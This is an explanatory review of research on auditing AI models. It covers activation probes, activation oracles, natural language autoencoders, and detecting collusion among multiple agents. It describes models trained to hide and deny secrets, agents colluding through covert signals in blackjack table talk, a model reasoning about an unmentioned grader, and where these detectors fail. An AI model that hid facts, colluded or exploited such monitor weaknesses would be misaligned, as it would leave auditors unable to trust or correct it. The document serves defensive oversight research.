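Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data are too convenient, because truth is the most noticeable property, true and false cases are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these features, and used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

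The researchers compared contrast-consistent search with several alternatives. One uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. Another trains a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to a hard task. They also tried plain prompting, and prompting with examples that the model had labelled itself over several rounds.

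The researchers wanted to make something other than truth noticeable, so they took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a remark that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. The researchers also tested whether the methods could identify factually correct statements among politicians' statements and similar political comments. Nearly every method sorted them by political leaning rather than by factual correctness.

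Uneven training data did less harm in mathematics than one might expect. Contrast-consistent search worked about as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but much worse when all were right. Results were poor on the task closest to a real audit, which was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5). The probe trained instead on easy statements about numbers scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

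To test how methods handle questions that have no answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics with political value judgments. A good method should give firm scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the value judgments. They measured the share of the total spread in scores that comes from the mathematics, which is 50% if a method treats both kinds alike and close to 100% for a good method. Every method without access to the true labels stayed below 60%, even though some sorted the mathematics well.

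In the vault case, a technician's note about the clock could act like the professor's remark, and most clocks are right most of the time. A question about the replay poses an even worse problem, because A's knowledge of its own clock leaves the chance of a replay at exactly 50%. A probe on A should return a middling score, but these methods may well return a confident yes or no.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many predictors would help, since at least one of them might track the truth. They summed the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighting each probe by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy task. Combinations built from principal components were the only methods that tracked factual correctness rather than politics when they were meant to. But no combination worked reliably across the datasets, and neither did using contrast-consistent search together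 with training on easy labels.

Even these scores may overstate how well the methods that use no labels work, because the researchers chose whichever end of the probe's scale gave the better result. An auditor without labels couldn't do that. The researchers also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

### Models that read activations

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains placeholders followed by a question in plain English. At each placeholder, the researchers add the other model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling it to the length of h:

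h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to answer questions about instructions given to the other model, or yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, it had to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from, which requires no human labels. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

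Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models, whose activations the oracles had not been trained on. When the prompts demanded the secret, an oracle named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier activation-reading method scored 52%, while having the model write the user's message scored 97%. An auditor with full access should therefore still try the text-only methods.

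Oracles also often guess wrong without showing any doubt. Nobody trained them to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when their confidence is low. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned open models on facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same model without oracle training.

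An oracle's answers may be biased toward whichever option the question mentions last, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses both orders and averages the results. An auditor can do the same with "shifted or right?" and "right or shifted?". Specializing an oracle can make it worse at reading activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that lost the ability to detect particular concepts after training on the activations of secret-keeping models.

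Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary English, without anyone having to ask the model a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Anthropic's researchers have used the method on their own models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that it revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

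Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model cannot report. They had a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the activations contained information about the writers that direct questions did not bring out. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone, so these questions would not be a good test for it.

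The descriptions also often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing made these less common by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description either, because the text may identify an activation without explaining it, much as a catalogue number identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early decoder by Slava Chalnev whose texts identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet linear probes were better than the texts at classifying the same activations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative during training, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this held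 on all their tests only for the first 100 rounds. After that, some results stopped improving or got worse even though the reconstructions kept getting better.

A probe with good labels is probably a better tool than an oracle or an autoencoder for a narrow question, such as the state of a clock. Oracles and autoencoders are more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask.

### Telling a missing fact from a hidden one

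If no method finds the state of the clock, A may be hiding it very well, or may not have that information. Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a fact might not appear in an autoencoder's description: the activations may not contain it, the training may not reward mentioning it, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to mention it. The Taboo models suggest a fourth, that the model has the fact but isn't using it at the moment, and the result looks the same in all of these cases.

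The auditor can learn how much an empty result means by running the same method on models known to hold the fact and on models known to lack it. Cywiński and colleagues did both. To confirm that their models had learned the secrets, they gave them tasks that require the secret, and the models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt. They also applied their activation methods to the original models, which had never learned the secrets. The auditor then guessed the Taboo word correctly in at most 30% of cases, less than the 42% it managed from the hints alone, because the irrelevant readings misled it. Its 85% success rate on the secret-keeping models therefore did come from the secret.

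The comparison was less clean for the coded instruction because a model assumed to lack a fact may have part of it. The original model can already decode some Base64, so reading its activations raised the score slightly, from 24% to 27%.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes subtracting the original model's activations from a Taboo model's and putting only the difference into words. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

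In the vault, the auditor could have two copies of A made. The first sees the clock and has been trained to deny it. The second does the same work with all information about the clock removed. The technician sets the clock at random many times, and the auditor applies the method to both copies. The method should be right half the time on the second copy. If it does better, the answer is coming from somewhere else, perhaps the wording of the prompts. The method's accuracy on the first copy indicates how well it would work on A if A were hiding something.

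How much an auditor learns from finding nothing depends heavily on how often the method recovers facts that a model holds. Suppose the auditor thinks A is equally likely to hold or lack some fact, and uses a method that never reports a fact the model lacks. If the method recovers the fact from 95% of the models known to hold it, finding nothing in A lowers the probability that A holds it from 50% to about 5%. If it recovers the fact in only 7% of cases, the best text-only result for the Taboo word, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 48%.

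These rates carry over to A only if the copy hides the fact in roughly the way A would, and the fact may be easier to recover from a trained copy. In an early draft of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models on little besides the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that methods that read activations looked unrealistically good on the Taboo models. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training. They warn that secrets that arise in normal training may be spread more widely through a model and harder to find. It would be prudent to train several denying copies in different ways and rely on the lowest recovery rate.

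## Reading the internal states of several models together

In the vault example, a probe for a replay fails on A or B alone, while a probe for each model's own clock can succeed. An auditor who can read both models could join their activations end to end and train a single probe for the replay, but a linear probe would fail here too. Let a be 1 if the camera's clock is right and −1 if it is shifted, and let b be the same for the recorder's clock. The footage is a replay when the product ab is −1, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. Across the four equally likely cases, neither a nor b is correlated with ab, so training pushes both weights to zero and the probe gives a 50% probability of a replay every time. The auditor has to supply the product as an extra input or use a nonlinear classifier, which might learn the answer from some quirk of the labelled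 cases.

An auditor who doesn't know which pieces matter can search for them. Suppose each of two models has 1,000 yes-or-no features that the auditor can read. The auditor can check each of the million pairs to see whether the footage is a replay when exactly one of the two features is present, and not otherwise. An unrelated pair passes this check on 20 labelled cases with probability 2^−20, so about one wrong pair will pass by accident. With 30 cases, the expected number of wrong pairs that pass is about 0.001. But if ten models each hold a piece, there are 10^30 combinations to check, so it is much better to know in advance which features to look for.

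Joint reading has had a more thorough test on a simpler question, which is whether some of the models are secretly working together.

### One probe per agent

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe a framework called HELIOS in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. It puts a probe on every agent (a model with a role in a shared task) and combines the probes' scores into one number for the group. The paper defines a subgroup as colluding if its members have communicated and all take a harmful action.

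Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. In the first, Core, four agents form a committee that chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Core has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, each with one honest run and one collusion run. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have instructions to push the worse option without revealing why, and a private channel in which to prepare. Of the 50 collusion runs, Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 in which both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination.

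The Transfer part has six other kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock recommendations and writing a news story. In the Stego part, the agents play blackjack. One colluder tracks the cards and signals through ordinary table talk whether the remaining deck is favourable, and the other bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code in private. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the deck was unfavourable.

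Rose and colleagues trained a linear probe on the Core collusion runs to distinguish colluders from honest agents. The probe's weights define a direction d in activation space, and an agent with activations z gets the score s = z·d. The team then used the probe on the other two parts without further training.

### Combining the scores when the colluders are unknown

If the auditor knew which models might be colluding and exactly how collusion changes the scores, the best test would use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed scores under collusion divided by their probability without it. If the auditor doesn't know which models might be colluding, they can compute this ratio for every possible subgroup of models and take the largest.

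Rose and colleagues show that two simple statistics amount to this if the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. "Peak Suspicion" is the highest score in the group, and fits the case where collusion raises one agent's score. "Deception Split" is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest, and fits the case where collusion raises two of four scores by the same amount. If the split is S, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio is S²/(2σ²).

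They also tried three statistics that lack such a derivation. "Activation Alignment" averages the similarity between agents' activations over all pairs of agents, without using the probe. "Sorted Concatenation" joins the agents' activations in order of their scores and trains a classifier on the result. The "Asymmetry Probe" is a classifier that uses the Deception Split and the variance, range and mean of the scores.

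To see why the choice matters, suppose honest agents' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the auditor sets each threshold so that 5% of honest groups cause a false alarm. For groups of four agents, the thresholds are 2.23 for the highest score, 2.39 for the split and 0.82 for the mean.

| Scores of the four agents | Highest score | Split | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6, 0.1, 0.0, −0.3 | **2.6 (alarm)** | 1.5 | 0.6 |
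| 2.0, 1.8, −0.6, −0.8 | 2.0 | **2.6 (alarm)** | 0.6 |
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | **1.85 (alarm)** |

Each statistic catches one group that the other two miss. The split misses the bottom group because all four scores are high, so there are no low scores to contrast them with. An auditor who uses all three statistics catches every group in the table, but could also falsely flag up to 15% of honest groups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every size of colluding group and every strength of signal, and they think there probably isn't one.

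The auditor faces the same choice in the vault. For two models, the natural version of the split is the higher score minus the lower. If the scores come from the two clock probes, this difference is large exactly when one clock is shifted and the other is right, which means the footage is a replay. The highest score would also be large when both clocks are shifted and the footage is live, so using it would cause a false alarm. The auditor therefore has to know how the models' pieces of information combine before choosing a statistic.

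### Detection figures

Rose and colleagues tested four open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. For each statistic, they report the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so guessing would give 0.5. On Core, they tested each field with a probe trained on the other 16, and every statistic reached at least 0.91. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for Transfer, then the figure for Stego.

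| Statistic | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
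| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

Activation Alignment performed worst on Transfer for three of the models and best for GPT-OSS-20B. Only three of the six Transfer tasks produced usable collusion runs for GPT-OSS-20B, because in the other three the agents refused to collude or their attempts failed the researchers' checks.

The detectors would perform worse in use than these averages suggest. When Rose and colleagues allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest runs, the best statistic detected 38% of the collusion runs on Transfer with Llama. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, an auditor would get 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 runs. Even the 1% rate is uncertain, because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no alarm on any of them.

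Detection was harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, no statistic scored above 0.64 on Transfer, although all stayed near 1 on Stego. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated slightly lowered most of the scores.

Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over many rounds. The auditor would turn each round's result into a bet whose expected payoff is at most 1 if the models are not colluding, multiply the payoffs, and raise the alarm once the product reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1% over any number of rounds. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this at scale.

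The probes were also compared with language models that read the table talk in the blackjack games. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusion games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, including the honest ones, when told only to look for anything suspicious. It made no mistakes when given a description of the card-counting threat and examples of similar signalling. When the examples came instead from Core, the source of the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 collusion games with no false alarms. So the probes were most useful when nobody knew in advance what the signalling would look like.

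### Collusion without instructions

All the colluders in NARCBench are instructed to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested whether the probes detect collusion that arises without instructions, using a task in which two Qwen agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough for a proper check, but some agents approve the work anyway. Agents did this in 229 of 480 rounds, and mentioned the coordination in their text in only two of those.

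Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment, which use the full activations, scored 0.73 and 0.64 on this task. The other three statistics, which use only the probe's scores, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. The direction that separated instructed colluders from honest agents was apparently of little use here.

The probe may have learned to recognize secret orders, because in NARCBench the colluders' orders are part of the text that the model has processed when the researchers record its activations. To guard against superficial cues, Rose and colleagues varied the wording, gave all four committee members the same final question, and confirmed that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. But a probe that detects secret orders would pass these checks, and it would find nothing in agents that have no such orders. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge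 that it is unclear whether the agents who approved each other's work were colluding or just showing poor judgement.

### From an alarm to the secret

An auditor with a perfect collusion detector may still not know what the models are hiding. In the blackjack example, an alarm means that some players probably share a secret, and the highest scores suggest which players they are, but neither reveals their code or whether the deck is favourable. In the vault example, the auditor might learn that A and B are hiding something together and still put the chance of a replay at 50%.

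To recover the secret, an auditor has to decode its content from the models' activations. For blackjack, the auditor would train a probe for the state of the deck, using labels that are easy to get because anyone can work out the count from the cards on the table. An auditor who has no idea what the secret is about cannot label anything and would have to start with tools that describe activations in words.

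Models may also have distributed knowledge when a collusion detector raises no alarm. If A and B are both honest and have never communicated, there is no collusion to detect, but they still have distributed knowledge of whether the footage is a replay.

### Different models, different coordinates

The auditor also needs a way to use one model's readings on another. Rose and colleagues tried a probe trained on Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120 numbers in each activation, on GPT-OSS-120B, which has 2,880, by cutting off the excess. The best statistic scored 0.74, but the test contained only four agents that had colluded, and they describe it as exploratory. Each model develops its own internal coordinates during training, so there is no reason to expect the first 2,880 numbers to mean the same thing in both. The scale can also differ greatly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering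 Favor the Same Directions*, compared activations for texts of the same class, such as true answers, and found an average variance of about 0.01 per number in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

One solution is to learn a map between the two spaces. The auditor has both models read the same texts and fits a matrix M and a constant vector m so that

h_A ≈ M h_B + m,

where h_A and h_B are the models' activations for the same text. To use A's probe on B, the auditor converts B's activations with this formula and applies the probe to the result. If the probe has weights w, this is the same as applying a probe with weights Mᵀw directly to B and adding a constant, because w·(M h_B) = (Mᵀw)·h_B.

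Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps in both directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using 12,800 unlabeled neutral texts. They then transferred probes for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. If the target's own probe scores 0.97, the transferred probe would score between 0.88 and 0.93.

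Steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, transferred less well than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. Across all 12, they kept between 44 and 93% of their effect. This weaker transfer matters less to an auditor, who needs to read the models' internal states rather than change them.

Earlier work mostly used models from one family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports moving probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, and moving directions that change the language of a reply from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 with directions from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*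 (2026) goes further, presenting evidence that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, a map that preserves lengths and angles.

A map only changes coordinates and adds no facts. It turns A's activations on reading the camera's log into roughly those B would have on reading the same log, without using B's knowledge of the recorder. If a technician can set the camera's clock but has no access to the recorder's, the auditor could train a probe for "this clock is shifted" on A and use the map to transfer it to B, which avoids the need for labelled examples from the recorder.

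Such a probe would first need testing on known cases. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. A map fitted to encyclopedia sentences might lose information as specific as a shifted clock.

### Feature dictionaries for two models

A map helps when the auditor already has a probe. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to probe for can use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features. But *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that a dictionary of features trained on one model applies only to that model, so two separate dictionaries don't show which features the models share. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once.

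The two models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into one list of features:

f = g(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b).

Here W_A and W_B are learned matrices, b is a learned constant, and g is a function that leaves most features at zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations from f with a separate decoder. Feature i therefore has two decoder vectors, d_i^A and d_i^B, which show how it appears in each model. Training penalizes long decoder vectors, and this shrinks a feature's vector in a model that doesn't use the feature, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes. The auditor can then compute the relative decoder norm

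R_i = |d_i^A| / (|d_i^A| + |d_i^B|).

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) treats a value near 1 as a sign that only the first model has the feature, and a value near 0.5 as a sign that both do. By the same formula, a value near 0 suggests that only the second model has it.

This works best when one model is a further-trained version of the other, because the two then share most of their features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) covers a harder case, in which the two models were trained separately from scratch. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every word, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The values of R did not form the usual three clusters. The crosscoder classed 18,940 features with values between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, but the paper concludes that the standard method overestimates how much such different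 models have in common. An auditor could therefore miss a piece of knowledge that only one model has.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes a remedy from earlier work. It reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features. Each of these features has two identical decoder vectors and a weaker penalty on how often it is active. The shared features capture most of what the models have in common, which leaves the rest of the dictionary free to represent the differences.

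However, models can share a feature without having the same facts. Both A and B may well have a feature for "this clock is shifted", and a crosscoder trained on identical texts would correctly class it as shared, even though the models have seen different clocks. To find that difference, the auditor has to compare the models' activations while each does its own work.

### Models that exchange activations

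*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) joins the activations of several agents into one vector H and assumes that H = f(Z), where Z is a set of hidden "thoughts" and f is an unknown function. A thought is shared if it influences the activations of two agents and private if it influences those of only one.

They prove that one can separate the thoughts two agents share from those only one of them has, and find out which agents have which thoughts, without labels. The proof requires that f loses no information and varies enough across cases for every dependence to show up. It also requires choosing the explanation in which thoughts influence as few parts of H as possible.

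The vault example illustrates this last requirement. The theorem deals with continuous quantities, so let a and b be the numbers of seconds by which the two clocks are shifted. One explanation has the thoughts a and b, where a influences only A and b influences only B. Another has the thoughts a and the difference a − b. It contains the same information, but B's activations depend on both thoughts, because b can only be calculated from the two together. The first explanation has fewer links, so the method should recover the two shifts and leave the auditor to compare them.

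The theorem doesn't show what each thought is about. The auditor would learn, for example, that variable 17 influences only A, but would still need a technician to shift the camera's clock and see whether variable 17 changes with it.

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with known hidden variables and recovered most of them in systems with up to 1,024 variables. They also built ThoughtComm, which uses an autoencoder to extract the thoughts from the agents' activations. It passes each agent the thoughts relevant to it as vectors placed before its text, with weights that depend on how many agents share each thought.

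The tests of ThoughtComm used two sets of mathematics problems and five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Three agents, all running on the same model, discussed each problem over two rounds. On the MATH set, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B was 44% for a single answer, 76% with an earlier method that fine-tunes the agents to work together, and 93% with ThoughtComm. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B, from 40% with the earlier method to 46% with ThoughtComm. ThoughtComm beat the earlier method in nine of the ten comparisons.

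These results show that exchanging activations can help agents solve problems. They are weaker evidence that the extracted variables are what the agents "think", since nobody knows a language model's true thoughts. The agents also all saw the same problem, so the test didn't require them to combine facts that were each known to only one agent.

An exchange like this also makes the auditor's work harder, because the agents send each other vectors as well as text. The transcript no longer contains everything that passes between them, so the auditor has to record the vectors too.

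## Letting the models pool their facts by discussion

The simplest way to combine A's fact with B's is to have the two models talk to each other. A written conversation leaves a record that the auditor can read, unlike an exchange of vectors. But the models may talk at length without mentioning the clocks. Psychologists have studied this problem in groups of people since the 1980s, and language models have it too.

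### Hidden profiles in human groups

Research on what psychologists call hidden profiles began with Garold Stasser and William Titus's 1985 paper *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. In a hidden-profile task, every member of a group receives some of the same facts, and these favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these favour the right option when the group combines them.

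Groups tend to talk about the facts that everyone already has, partly because more people can bring them up. If each of four members has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance. Repetition then makes the shared facts seem more important than they are.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 25 years of such experiments in a meta-analysis. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Consilience*, groups discussed far more common information than unique information, and found the right option significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

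### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted these experiments for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. The result is HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents lead a village that has to evacuate. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

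- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out West City. The truck and the fire together rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by the driveway. The fire means little to an agent that doesn't know where the truck is, so these facts complement each other, though less strictly than the two clocks do.

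Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 write another 200. They kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time when it had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when it had only one agent's share.

They then tested 15 models available in 2025, from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Nobody told the agents that the others might have different facts. After discussion, agents chose the right option in 30.1% of cases on average, while single agents who had all the facts from the start did so in 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67% after discussion, 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone was therefore a poor guide to how well a group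 of its copies would solve them together.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for choosing correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but better at getting the facts out of each other. Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the model.

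### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can fail because its members don't disclose their facts, or because they disclose them but draw the wrong conclusion. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues varied the discussion, using GPT-4.1 and the same three tasks.

| Condition | Agents choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes every round | 10.0% |
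| Agents learn that their facts may differ | 36.7% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents takes a dissenting stance | 49.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 96.7% |
| Single agents with all the facts, no discussion | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 can combine the facts, since it solved nearly every task when the agents were forced to disclose them. Forgetting doesn't explain the failures, because results got worse when summaries kept everything the agents had said in view. A summary can't contain a fact that nobody has mentioned. Longer discussions didn't bring the facts out. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13% at 20.

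The prompts may explain some of the gap between 47% for an instruction to share everything and 97% for forced disclosure. Each agent received its shared and unshared facts unlabeled and in random order, and had to keep every message to one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task had eight facts and room for perhaps two or three in each message, so it had to guess which ones the others lacked.

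The dissenting agent helped by disturbing an early consensus. Unlike a debater, it had no assigned option to defend and no judge to convince. Adding more dissenters was less useful, with 34% for two and 24% for three.

The agents also did better after forced disclosure than single agents did with all the facts. Those single agents answered without any discussion, so discussion may well improve the inference once the facts are shared. Three tasks are too few to be sure of this.

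Discussion tended to help larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and less than 1 in groups of seven. Li and colleagues used different tasks for each group size, and only five to seven tasks for each size other than four, so the exact figures are unreliable. But one would expect some decline, because the instructions for generating the tasks required every unshared fact to be necessary. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of disclosing its unshared fact, the group hears all of them 51% of the time with three agents and 21% of the time with seven.

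### Newer models and unvoiced dissent

Newer models still have this problem. When Babu and colleagues ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, groups that took turns speaking solved 43% of the tasks, while single agents given all the facts solved 95%.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in these discussions in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They wrote their own hidden-profile tasks and ran nine models on them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. In every round, each agent could post its recommendation and at most one of its private facts. The researchers also asked each agent for its answer in a separate query and told it that nobody would see the reply. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if its private answer differed from the majority's but it then posted the majority's answer.

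They describe a discussion with three rates. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority withholds its dissent with probability c. If it does, its private answer switches to the majority's with probability a. The third rate, γ, measures how much more often agents who see dissent change from a wrong answer to the right one than the other way round. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied in each round by

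Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

This share grows only if Λ is greater than 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 16% per round if agents withhold 40% of their dissent, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70%.

Mansuri and colleagues found that the further a group was above its own limit, the less it gained from discussion. This held on their own tasks, on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but a fourth set of questions showed no clear relation. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning also made discussion more useful, because agents then adopted the majority's answer less readily.

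For an auditor, the more important result is that better reasoning improved the models' use of shared facts but not their disclosure of them. Models that reason before answering mostly shared evidence for the option they already preferred. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but then more often failed to draw the conclusion.

Forcing agents always to state their private answer was not enough to make up for this. Only GPT-4o-mini, out of four models, gained noticeably. The other three already gave the same answer in public as in private. Mansuri and colleagues also report that their formula underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority. These recoveries happen when an agent reveals a hidden fact, but the formula tracks only answers.

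### Directing the conversation

If agents don't volunteer their facts, a controller can ask for them. Babu and colleagues built Consilience, a system in which a controller decides what kind of contribution should come next in the discussion. The controller has no facts of its own and doesn't answer the question.

Before each round, every agent reports a probability for each option. From these reports and the transcript, the system computes a score J, where lower is better. Uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature agreement raise J, and new evidence lowers it. Agreement counts as premature if the group assigns one option more than 70% probability early on even though the latest message contained little new evidence.

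The controller then proposes one of four moves. It can challenge the leading option, ask a dissenter to explain, request a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. A fixed rule picks the speaker. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other moves go to the agent that has spoken least. Some versions of the controller can also call a vote.

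A calibrated threshold then screens the proposal. The system tries out every available move from the same point in the discussion, each time generating the message and the agents' new probabilities. The regret of a move is the J it leads to minus the lowest J that any of the moves leads to. To set the threshold, Babu and colleagues collect the regrets of the controller's proposals in n earlier discussions that reached the same round, and take the k-th smallest, where

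k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 earlier discussions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If the proposal's regret is above the threshold, the system makes the move with the lowest regret instead, so the thresholds mainly determine which move comes next. The discussion ends when the controller calls a vote, a fixed stopping rule applies, or the rounds run out.

The method guarantees that if the new discussion is statistically like the earlier ones, the controller's proposal stays within the threshold at least 90% of the time in any given round. The guarantee concerns J, and Babu and colleagues state that it does not extend to the group's answer. Replacing moves in earlier rounds can also make later rounds unlike the calibration data.

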